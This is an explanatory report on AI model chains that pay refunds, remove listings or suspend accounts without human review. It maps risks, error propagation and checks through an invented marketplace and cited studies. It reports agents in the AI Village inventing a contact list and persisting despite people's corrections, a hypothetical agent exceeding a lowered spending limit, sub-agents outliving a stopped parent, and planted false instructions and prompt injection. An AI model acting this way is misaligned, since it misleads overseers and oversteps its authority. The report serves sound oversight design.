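# Chains of AI calls that act without human review: payments, content moderation and account decisions

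## What a chain of AI calls is and how it comes to act alone

A chain of AI calls is a series of requests to AI models in which one model's output becomes part of the next model's input. Most of the models are language models, which take in text and produce text. Many chains end in something harmless, such as a summary or a draft reply that an employee can throw away. Others end in a program that pays a claim, takes down a post or locks an account, sometimes before anyone at the company has looked at the case. A consequential action is one that changes someone's money, published content or account access.

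A hypothetical online marketplace receives 9,600 complaints a day, or 400 an hour around the clock. All its figures are invented. Four models handle each complaint. The intake model turns the buyer's message into a case record. The investigation model looks up the order, the delivery and the seller's history. The decision model uses the findings to pick an outcome, and the execution model carries it out. The execution model can refund the buyer, remove the listing or suspend the seller without an employee seeing the case first.

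### How text becomes a payment

A language model only produces text, so to act on the outside world it needs a tool, which is a program it can call, such as the marketplace's refund interface. The developer lists each tool's name, what it does and which details it needs in the model's input. When the execution model is told to refund a buyer for a broken lamp, it writes a short structured request such as `refund(order: 48213, amount: 38.00)`. Ordinary software around the model picks out the request, runs the refund program with the marketplace's credentials, and adds the result (paid, or an error) to the model's input. The model then writes its next text, perhaps a note to the buyer or a second attempt at the refund.

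*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, calls this software the harness. A harness will run any well-formed request that it has permission to run, unless a programmer has added a check, such as a rule against refunds above the price of the order or a pause until a person clicks "approve". Whether a chain acts alone therefore depends more on the harness than on the model. If the same model writes the same refund request at two companies, one harness may pay it immediately while the other holds it for a person to approve.

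The models also pass text to each other. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, a result or a request to another, either in free prose or as a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a sentence that is accurate but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. On a form, the airport field would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

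### Fixed workflows and agents

In the marketplace, ordinary code sets the order of the four stages, which makes the chain a workflow. Intake always comes before investigation, and no model can change that. An agent is a language model in a loop with software that lets it plan, use tools, see the result and continue. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) similarly says that an agent decides for itself how to reach the goal instead of following a script, as a workflow does.

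Workflows and agents are easy to combine. The marketplace's investigation model, for example, is an agent inside a workflow. Its sequence of steps isn't written in advance. For one complaint it may check only the parcel's tracking record, while for another it may then read forty earlier complaints about the same seller.

A company can also let a model decide the order of the stages. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up and assigns work, and a sub-agent receives part of it. Fortune (2025) described four "super agents" at Walmart that act as managers and route tasks to more specialised agents. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising an earlier Gradient Institute study, notes that an orchestrator gives people a single point to oversee. But its mistakes reach every sub-agent below it, and those sub-agents generally can't see the whole task. An orchestrator in the marketplace could decide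 that a complaint looked obvious and skip the investigation.

The execution graph is the map of which model or program calls which, what passes between them, and which actions they can trigger. Strictly speaking, a chain is one path through that graph, from an input to an action. The marketplace's graph is nearly a straight line that splits three ways at the end. With an orchestrator, it would look more like a web, and some of its paths would become known only while the system was running.

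Most companies seem to prefer something close to a fixed sequence of steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of its 20 case studies. One of these always runs a coverage lookup, then a review of medical necessity, then a search for risks, and the agent works freely only within each subtask. In the study's wider survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, marketplaces and financial firms, found a similar pattern in mid-2026. Outside coding, they saw few systems that deliberately connect several agents, and the customer-facing ones typically pass a case from a router to a specialist, with one agent active at a time.

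Twenty case studies and a round of consultations provide little evidence about a whole economy. The step counts are also less reassuring than they seem, because an AI system can issue a refund in one step.

### Approval, monitoring and neither

How freely a chain chooses its steps is separate from what it may do without a person involved. A company can put people in three different places.

- **Approval before each action.** The chain reaches a human checkpoint and waits until a person approves, changes or rejects the action. In the marketplace, the lamp refund sits in a queue.
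- **Monitoring with power to intervene.** People watch the chain during or after its run and can stop it or correct it, but no action waits for them. The refund goes out at once. A supervisor who needs fifteen minutes to spot a fault will find that 100 more cases have gone through.
- **No human involvement.** The chain acts, and nobody looks unless the buyer or the seller complains.

One chain can use all of these, sending large refunds to a person for review and settling small ones by itself, so a single label for the whole system is nearly useless. The insurer Allianz is an example.

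### What deployed systems decide alone

Reid and colleagues name three live systems with some authority over claims, refunds or negotiations: Allianz's Nemo, SiriusXM's Harmony, and Pactum's negotiating agents at Walmart. The companies' own accounts of that authority are more mixed.

Allianz's Nemo handles claims in Australia for food that spoils in a power cut, up to 500 Australian dollars. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes its seven agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent watches over data security. Other agents check the policy, look for a weather event that fits the claim, search for signs of fraud and work out the amount. An audit agent then writes up these decisions for a claims professional. The run takes less than five minutes and stops before payment. A person makes the payment decision, and Allianz states that payout decisions are "never automated".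 Reid and colleagues write that Nemo's agents "resolve" simple claims, which suggests more autonomy than Allianz describes.

A later Allianz article, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, explains that Nemo escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, but doesn't repeat that a person also decides every payment. The omission may be loose wording, or it may reflect a different rule, and anyone judging the system should ask which rule is in force.

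Allianz does pay some claims without human review first. In its German pet health insurance, software reads the vet's invoice, and models check details such as the date and policy number against the policy. Uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz says 49.7% of claims were fully automated in 2025. Staff check samples, according to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, but they do this to monitor the system, not to approve each payment. As Allianz describes it, this is a simple fixed workflow, yet it can pay claims without a person's approval, which Nemo's seven agents cannot do. Allianz uses the phrase "human in the loop" for both systems. For Nemo, it means that a person decides each payout, while in the company's general principles it means that people monitor the AI and can step in.

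Harmony is the AI customer-service agent of SiriusXM, a North American radio company. In the Gradient study, Reid and colleagues say it has the authority to issue refunds. Sierra, which built Harmony, says it refreshes car radio signals, takes payments and updates billing details, and a later Sierra announcement adds subscription management and technical troubleshooting. Sierra mentions neither refunds nor employee approval in either account, so the claim about refunds is supported only by one sentence in the Gradient study.

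Pactum's agents negotiate discounts and payment terms with a company's suppliers. Fortune (2021) named Walmart as a client. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* explains that people set limits before a campaign starts. The agent settles any deal within those limits, and the rest go to the buyer's team. In one illustration, the agent asks for a 2% discount and the supplier offers 1.5%. Because 1.5% is within the approved range, the agent accepts without a person approving the deal.

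Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart negotiates replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently bought items without human approval, and they place it at the fully autonomous end of their scale. They don't say whose software it uses. At the shipping company Maersk, by contrast, an expert approves the final agreement. Walmart (2025) was more guarded about its agents in general, saying it was still evaluating which actions suit them and where human approval remains essential.

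### Why the human step disappears

Suppose a careful review in the marketplace takes three minutes (again an invented figure). At 400 complaints an hour, the company needs 20 reviewers working around the clock, or 60 eight-hour shifts a day. If all 60 people work the day shift instead, a buyer who complains just after they go home waits up to 16 hours. The company could cut the review to 20 seconds and manage with two or three people at a time. But a reviewer with 20 seconds will mostly accept what the machine proposes, a tendency called automation bias. The review then adds expense and delay without stopping much, which makes it easy to argue for removing it. Reid and colleagues list this mismatch between the pace of agents and the pace of reviewers as a risk factor in its own right.

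It is less clear than vendors suggest how much time a company saves by removing human approval. Allianz reports that Nemo cut the time to settle small claims from around seven days to less than one. In Allianz's first account, a person still decided every payout, and the saving came from automating the checks before that decision. German pet claims need no human approval, and simple ones take a few hours to pay. The products and countries differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that automating the checks saves a lot of time and removing the approval saves less.

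Cost and volume are stronger reasons to let a chain act alone, particularly where nobody would otherwise do the work. Pactum targets the "tail" of small suppliers that no buyer has time to call. By its own count, its campaign agents have run more than 50,000 negotiations and won over $21 million in discounts. That is roughly $420 per negotiation, though some were about payment dates and never sought a discount. Few companies would pay a negotiator to spend an afternoon on that, or a manager to approve the result. Insurers have a similar reason to automate storm claims, since thousands can arrive in the same week and they can't hire for the peak.

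Unlike Pactum's clients, the marketplace has to answer its complaints anyway, so the AI calls replace reviewers who would otherwise have judged them. Those reviewers are also the last people who could notice that a complaint contains text written to steer the models, an attack known as prompt injection. Removing them saves the same three minutes per request, whether the request is for a $38 refund or the suspension of a seller who depends on the shop for income.

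## Mapping the chain and ranking its actions

Before the marketplace decides where to keep its reviewers, it needs to know which complaints can lead to a suspension and how. To find out, someone lists the parts of the chain, draws the links between them, marks where outside text enters and which actions are consequential, and traces every path from that text to those actions. The marketplace's map is invented, like its earlier figures.

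### Listing the parts

The list covers every model, program, credential, shared file and memory store. A credential is a key, password or account that lets software into another system, and a memory store holds notes an agent keeps from one case to the next. The marketplace has four models, the code that runs them in order, three lookup programs (for orders, deliveries and seller histories) and three action programs (for refunds, removals and suspensions). All four models log in through one account, `complaints-service`. The investigation model also keeps a file of notes on sellers. It adds a line after each case and reads the file when another complaint arrives about the same seller.

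The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, suggests recording where each agent runs, which systems it can access, which credentials it holds, who approved it and who owns it. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for an agent registry that borrows from software package registries, adds the agent's inputs and outputs and the other components it depends on.

Starting from the actions and working backwards is safer than asking each department for its list of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an HR agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with IT agents that grant access and finance agents that set up payroll. Each department could list its own agent correctly without anyone writing down the route from a new-hire form to a salary payment. At the marketplace, a separate catalogue team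 runs an agent that checks the quality of listings. The complaints team doesn't think of that agent as part of the chain, but the agent reads and edits the same seller notes.

### Drawing the links

Direct calls are easy to draw because they appear in the code, but indirect links take more work. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. For example, the catalogue agent and the investigation model never exchange messages, but if the catalogue agent notes that a seller's photos look copied, that note can appear as evidence in a complaint about a late parcel.

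A false belief can spread far this way. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that then came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Reid and colleagues report that four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A refund system is very different from an open-ended experiment, but the same thing could happen wherever several agents write to a file and nobody records where each entry came from. The map should therefore show who can write to each shared file, as well as who reads it.

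### Tracing outside text to an action

Outside text is anything that someone beyond the company can write or influence. The marketplace's models read it in the buyer's message, the seller's replies, listing descriptions, couriers' delivery notes and any words visible in a buyer's photo. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful checklist of five boundaries where text can start to act as an instruction: between the agent and its user, its tools, its actions and other agents, and between the whole system and its surroundings. The tool boundary is easy to overlook. A model often reads a tool's description before using the tool, so a description written by another company is outside text too.

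The three consequential actions go on the map next. Adding a line to the seller notes isn't one of them, but a path to a suspension can run through that line. Four of the marketplace's paths look like this:

| Outside text | Route | Action | Check on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's message | The four models in order | Refund | Code blocks refunds above the order price |
| Buyer's message | The four models in order | Suspension | None |
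| Buyer's message | Seller notes, then a later complaint | Suspension | None |
| Listing description | Catalogue agent, seller notes, then a later complaint | Removal | None |

An instruction telling the decision model to suspend accounts only for serious fraud doesn't count as a check, because the model can fail to follow it. A second model that reviews the decision provides some protection, but less than it seems to if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

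It also helps to write down what each check would catch. The refund rule stops a $380 refund for a $38 lamp, but not a $38 refund to a buyer who received the lamp intact.

### Ranking the actions

The operator then ranks the actions by how much harm a wrong one does, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly the harm occurs, how many people it affects, and whether those people are users of the chain or third parties. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending high-impact or irreversible ones to a person. They would also have a person review any action that is new, that reaches outside the organisation or in which the system has little confidence. They leave the thresholds to the operator, who knows the consequences of a mistake.

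| | Refund of $38 | Removal of one listing | Suspension of a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | $38 | $40 of sales a day | $600 of sales a day |
| Can the marketplace undo it? | Rarely, but it can absorb the loss | It can restore the listing, not the lost sales | It can restore the account, not the lost sales or customers |
| Speed of the harm | Complete at once | Grows daily | Grows daily |
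| People affected | None outside the company | The seller and would-be buyers | The seller, any staff, and buyers with open orders |
| Who bears it | The marketplace | A third party | A third party |

Reversibility is the easiest of these to get wrong, because an action that the software can undo may still cause permanent losses. An employee at the marketplace can lift a suspension with one click, but a wrongly suspended seller who waits three days for an appeal loses $1,800 in sales, equal to about 47 lamp refunds, and lifting the suspension doesn't recover them. A refund may be unrecoverable once it has been sent to the buyer's bank, so a ranking based only on what the software can undo would put refunds above suspensions and miss the seller's larger loss.

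The seller is also in a weaker position than the buyer. The buyer started the case, supplied the evidence and will notice if the refund doesn't arrive. The seller may not learn of a complaint until the shop is shut down, and the person who complained may be a rival.

A small refund still needs limits, because the chain can repeat it. If a supervisor took fifteen minutes to spot a fault, and every case in that time ended in an unjustified $38 refund, the marketplace would lose $3,800. A cap on total refunds per hour would limit that loss, and staff could check a sample afterwards. A similar cap on suspensions would do little, because even the first wrongful suspension does its full damage to the seller. A suspension needs a person's approval before it takes effect, or at least a delay in which the seller can respond.

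Removing the listing is harder to rank, because waiting for a reviewer can also do harm. If the lamp has dangerous wiring, more people buy it every hour that the listing stays up, but a removal for a misleading photo can wait. The ranking may therefore need separate entries for the same action, depending on the reason for it or who pays. If the marketplace charged refunds to sellers, a third party would pay even the $38.

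Scoring the five answers and adding up the scores could make a suspension look acceptable because it is rare, even though the affected seller loses a week's income.

### What maps usually miss

People tend to draw the chain as they designed it, with every step succeeding. Suppose the refund program pays the $38 but its confirmation times out. The execution model receives an error and tries again, and the buyer gets $76. The map needs an arrow back to the refund program, with a limit on retries. The seller notes create a slower loop. If the investigation model writes "repeated complaints" after one doubtful case, those words become evidence in the next case, and the model may then write something stronger.

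Some agents start other agents, which exist only while the system is running, so a map can't list them by name. It can record which agents may start others, how many they may start, with which permissions, and how long the new ones may run. The time limit matters because sub-agents can keep running after someone has stopped their parent.

The marketplace's shared account, `complaints-service`, permits several more calls that belong on the map. The designers meant only the execution model to suspend sellers, but the intake model uses the same account, which has permission to call the suspension program. Only the list of tools in the intake model's harness keeps it from suspending anyone, and one configuration mistake could remove that barrier. The map should show every call that a credential permits, in a different colour from the calls that the designers intended. The log also records only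 the account, so it wouldn't show which model had made a wrong suspension.

The Cloud Security Alliance lists shared service accounts among the most common ways for agents to log in. In *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), it reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

Old permissions are even harder to see. Last December, the marketplace let its catalogue agent hide listings during the holiday rush, and nobody withdrew the permission in January. The agent hasn't used it since, so recent logs don't show it. But the text of a seller's listing could still directly cause the agent to hide a listing, and only a review of what each account may do would reveal this.

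Withdrawing a permission doesn't always work either. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a several-day negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. So the map should also record when each agent checks its permissions.

### Who governs the other end of each link

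Some links lead to agents that the operator doesn't control. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can read all the logs, change any agent's permissions, test the whole system and switch it off. Renting a model from an AI company doesn't change the tier, because in this classification the operator and the vendor count as jointly deploying one agent.

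In federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under rules they negotiate themselves or accept from a platform. Each operator sees and controls only its own side, so it can't inspect how another company built or configured its agent, and it can't reverse a completed deal alone. The rules can make up for some of these limits with common message formats, a shared identity system, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes.

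In open environments, nobody sets common rules. An operator may not know who runs the agent at the other end, or whether the other party is an agent. The operator still controls its own agents' tools and spending limits, and it can refuse to deal with strangers. Operators are advised to assume that any counterparty may be hostile.

The marketplace appears to fall under singular governance because it runs all four models. But if a buyer's AI assistant writes the complaint, the system includes an agent that the marketplace doesn't govern. That link is federated if the buyer is trusted and has accepted the terms of use, and open if the buyer is a stranger using a public web form. On similar grounds, Reid and colleagues place Allianz's Nemo and SiriusXM's Harmony under federated governance, because customers or their AI browsers use these services on the company's terms.

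A boundary can also fall within a company, because an "organisation" in the paper can be a single division or team. If the complaints team can't read the catalogue agent's logs or stop it without asking, the two teams need an agreement about the seller notes much as two companies would.

The tier shows how far an operator's control reaches, not how much harm an action does. A mistaken suspension costs the seller $600 a day in any tier.

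### How many organisations keep an inventory

The most direct figures come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Strata. It found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, 32% had records that weren't updated in real time, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, and 8% had none. So about half had some kind of list, which is the first step in mapping the chain. 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere they operated.

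Those lists may well be incomplete. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found unknown AI agents at 82% of organisations. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, Token Security commissioned the survey, and 418 IT and security professionals answered it online. Vendors backed both surveys, and both rely on what respondents said about their own employers.

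Research and official evidence is more independent but less direct. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) started from 95 candidate agents, but it catalogues available products, not what customers have connected to them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies for fiscal year 2022. Five were comprehensive, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

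The US Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses only in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Its officials told GAO that they couldn't determine why, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. The inventory had seven entries, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Even a perfect list of AI uses could leave out the links between agents. Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), reviewed selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees and warned more generally that governance and assurance were not keeping pace with AI adoption.

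Vendors' surveys describe far more connected systems. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that 97% of 900 technology leaders run agents that call other agents, while only 27% define who is accountable across the chain. The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with the consultations by Reid and colleagues, who found few deliberately connected agents outside coding. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, and its respondents may have counted coding assistants that start their own helper agents. Unplanned connections could also explain some of the gap. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey by the security vendor Salt in which 77% of respondents said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed. Only 12.5% could consistently trace a complete path from the first instruction to the outcome.

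## Estimating how errors grow along the chain

Each of the marketplace's four models may be right most of the time, but the buyer and the seller see only the result of the whole chain. The simplest estimate assumes that the steps fail independently and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. A chain of n steps, each right with probability p, is then right with probability pⁿ. Suppose each model is right 98% of the time (an invented figure, like the marketplace's others). The chain is right with probability 0.98⁴, or about 0.922, so about 745 of the day's 9,600 cases end in the wrong outcome.

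| Each step is right | The four-step chain is right | Wrong cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81.5% | 1,781 |
| 98% | 92.2% | 745 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 378 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 38 |

The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. If the investigation model gets 98% of whole investigations right, the chain has four steps. If it gets 98% of single lookups right and each investigation needs seven lookups, the chain has ten steps and is right only 82% of the time.

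None of the formula's assumptions holds exactly in practice, and they don't all fail in the same direction.

### Errors on the same cases

Some complaints are hard for every model, such as one about a parcel that the courier left with an unnamed neighbour. If one failure is enough to spoil the outcome and nothing repairs it, the number of cases that end wrongly each day ranges from 192, when all four models fail on the same 2% of complaints, to 768, when no two models fail on the same complaint. The formula's 745 is therefore close to the worst case.

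The 192 cases would be harder to find, though, because every model would get them wrong and none could correct another. Correlated errors can reduce the number of wrong outcomes in a chain while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

### Errors between the steps

The 98% also applies only if each model receives good input. Suppose the intake model records "problem with delivery" for a lamp that arrived broken, and the investigation model checks whether the parcel arrived. The parcel did arrive, so the buyer gets nothing. Both models might still pass if tested separately.

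*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, which examined more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and found 14 types of failure. These fell into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the result. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes.

An operator can't tell from a list of failure types how many early mistakes survive to the end of the chain. Later research has followed individual errors from step to step. *MASIF* (2026), for example, distinguishes repairs by the agent that made the mistake, repairs by another agent at the same level, and interventions by the orchestrator.

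### Repairs and new mistakes

A slightly better formula allows for repairs. Let e be the share of cases that are already wrong when they reach a step. The step repairs a share r of those, and it spoils a share h of the cases that were right. Afterwards, the share of wrong cases is

e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × h

Suppose the marketplace's first model is wrong on 2% of cases, and each later model fixes 30% of the errors it receives and introduces errors into 2% of the correct cases. After four steps, 4.9% of cases are wrong, or about 472 a day instead of 745. In a very long chain, the error rate would settle at h ÷ (h + r), or 6.25%, whereas under pⁿ a long enough chain would get almost everything wrong.

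The same formula shows when an extra checking step is worthwhile. If 10% of cases are wrong before the check, a model with these rates repairs 288 of them and spoils 173 correct ones, so it helps. If only 5% are wrong, it repairs 144 and spoils 182, which leaves the marketplace with 38 more wrong cases. A checker that improves a poor chain can damage a good one, because a good chain has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil.

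### Chains that reduced errors

Several recent experiments measured these effects, and some of their chains reduced errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues connected GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B in chains that wrote about ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each later model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The 250 two-agent runs and 250 three-agent runs produced 1,250 outputs.

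The researchers split each output into separate claims and gave the output a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more unsupported content. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's assessment. Between the first and last agents, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains.

But factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, and the claim-by-claim results help to explain why. Of the claims the researchers followed from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. It "overcorrected" another 4%, meaning it damaged or removed something true. Some of the improvement therefore came from saying less. That may be harmless in an essay about DNA, but if the marketplace's decision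 model drops an uncertain line such as "seller says the buyer signed for the parcel", the seller loses a defence.

The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and LLaMA always went last in the three-agent chains, so the lower score might only show that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. A further test with six different orders suggests that both the chain and the choice of last model mattered. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged about 0.418 when it went first, so it did better with earlier answers to work from.

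In tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, a model given retrieved documents was more factually accurate than the three-agent chain. It scored 0.798 in one comparison and 0.815 in another, against 0.769 for the chain. For the marketplace, this suggests spending money on a better lookup before adding a fifth model.

### Chains that increased errors

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, found that some chains did better than a single model and others did much worse. He tested them on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and school exam subjects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. He filled these roles with eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model.

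On the programming questions, Gemini alone was right 99.2% of the time. When two Gemini steps passed their answer to GPT-4o in a plain handoff, accuracy fell to 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o achieved alone. GPT-4o had evidently replaced many correct answers with its own. A chain that started with GPT-4o and ended with Gemini reached 99.2%. If the last model is free to answer the question again, its accuracy may matter more than anything earlier in the chain.

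Barrak also measured how often each model repaired or spoiled an answer. Claude was the best executor, with a repair rate of 10.0%, compared with 1.3% for Gemini. These rates are a limited measure of the models' ability, because Gemini never worked as executor after GPT-4o, whose plans contained the most mistakes, and so had fewer errors to repair. The rates also appear to be shares of all answers rather than of the wrong ones, so an operator can't use them as r and h in the formula above.

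Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for connecting agents, each with three or four agents. They planted one false but plausible statement, an outdated notice about a data source, in the standing instructions of the agent that first received work. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the false notice, and in the sixth, 89% did.

However, a model has good reason to follow its standing instructions. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a plain false claim into an ordinary message, and in all but one setting it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. The exception was 46.7%. An outdated returns policy in the marketplace's standing instructions is therefore a much bigger danger than a wrong date in one case record, and it would affect every relevant complaint until somebody noticed. (The false claims spread far more readily when the researchers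 disguised them as company policy, but that is an attack, and the next section deals with attacks.)

How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent. An error planted in a worker agent reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. If the marketplace replaced its fixed workflow with a central agent, that agent should get the most testing.

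Xie and colleagues describe this spread with an epidemic model, in which an error spreads widely when β × ρ(A) is greater than δ. β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one message, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) measures how strongly the agents' messages feed back into each other. The rule is useful for groups of agents that keep exchanging messages, but not for a one-way chain like the marketplace's, which has no feedback and so a ρ(A) of zero. The rule never predicts an outbreak in such a chain, yet errors in the researchers' own one-way chains still reached most of the agents, because they only had to survive each handoff. If an intake mistake has a 90% chance (another invented figure) of surviving each of the marketplace's three handoffs, 73% of such mistakes reach the execution model.

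### Why a second model is a weak check

One safeguard is to have a second model judge the same complaint and to act only when both agree. This works well if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

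The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. An operator needs both numbers.

Suppose the marketplace adds a second decision model. Each model alone is wrong on 5% of complaints, or 480 a day. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 24. But some complaints are hard for both, so suppose they are both wrong on 3%, or 288. If 60% of those wrong answers match, the day looks like this:

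| What happens | Cases a day | Do the models disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Only one model is wrong | 384 | Yes |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 115 | Yes |
| Both are wrong, with the same answer | 173 | No |

The comparison sends 499 cases to a person, which takes about 25 hours at three minutes each, compared with 480 hours to review everything. Those cases include 307 of the first model's 480 errors, so the second model helps. But the other 173 errors still go through because both models agree on the wrong answer. If the models' errors were independent, that number would be about 14.

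The 60% depends on the number of possible answers. If the only options are "refund" and "no refund", two wrong models always agree, so all 288 cases would go through.

How often models are wrong together depends on the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. That would be almost impossible if the errors were independent, though the answer key may have been wrong for some of them. In an extreme case from Kim and colleagues, two models from different companies were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of those.

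Adding more models doesn't necessarily reduce errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. On these questions, though, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

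Better models don't remove the difficulty either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. They also found that a model marking the answers of less accurate models gave them too much credit, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. For the same reason, an operator who uses a model to estimate e, r and h may get figures that are too favourable. A related problem arises when a model judges an appeal against a similar model's decision.

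These experiments used multiple-choice questions, and refund disputes are messier, so the marketplace can't take its own rate of shared errors from them. But the results make assuming that errors are independent a poor default.

### When agents read each other's answers

The models in those leaderboard tests never saw each other's answers. Agents in a chain usually do, so they can also come to agree on something false by influencing each other. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents discussing a decision over several rounds. The majority's view tended to win even when the moderating agent had initially opposed it. In other simulations, the researchers presented one agent as an authority, and the agents after it dropped plans that followed the required standards in favour of its view.

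Conformity needs a different remedy from correlated errors. If the second decision model sees "the first reviewer recommends suspension", its agreement may partly reflect that recommendation rather than the evidence. The second model should receive the evidence and give its own answer before it sees the first reviewer's. This prevents copying, but two models can still misread the same evidence in the same way.

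The AI Village's invented 93-person contact list seemed better supported as agents passed the claim around. After one agent created an empty file for the list, there seemed to be two sources for it, but the file existed only because of the original claim. The agents' agreement therefore added no evidence that the list was real, however many of them believed in it.

The same can happen in the marketplace's seller notes, where one buyer's accusation looks like two if the next investigation repeats it. Each note should therefore include the ID number of the complaint or record it came from, and the decision model should count distinct sources instead of repeated statements.

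### Structured handoffs

A structured handoff replaces free prose with a form whose required fields the next program can check. For the marketplace, the investigation model's form might have fields for the order number, the delivery status, the courier record that supports it, the seller's reply, and anything the model couldn't establish. If the courier record is missing, ordinary code sends the case back.

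Barrak reports large gains from such handoffs. In his structured version, software checked each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format, and the critic received both earlier answers. A chain of three Claude steps rose from 61.4% to 97.6% on the programming questions. The chain that had fallen to 71.7% after GPT-4o's final step rose to 98.4%.

The handoff probably did not cause most of the first gain. Claude alone was right on 53.5% of the programming questions, but as planner in the structured chains it was right on 96.1%. The planner comes first and receives no handoff, so something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the way the software read the answers. The two later Claude steps added less than two percentage points. The evidence that structure helps is stronger on the exam questions, where GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time as planner and a structured chain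 of three GPT-4o steps reached 77.2%. On the logic questions, the structured version changed most results by only a few points. The structured version also cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the typical wait rose from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25 in the heavier arrangements.

Even without a 36-point gain, forms are useful because they expose missing information, but they don't show whether a complete answer is true. A required field may lead a model to invent a value, so the form must accept "unknown", with a rule for what happens next. A form also leaves out whatever its designer didn't anticipate, which is one reason to keep the buyer's original message attached.

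### A final check against the original request

Attaching the message also lets the marketplace check the proposed action against the original complaint. If a buyer asked for a replacement lamp and the chain proposes suspending the seller, a checker that reads only the decision model's summary may find the proposal reasonable. With the buyer's message and the order record, the checker can see that nobody alleged fraud.

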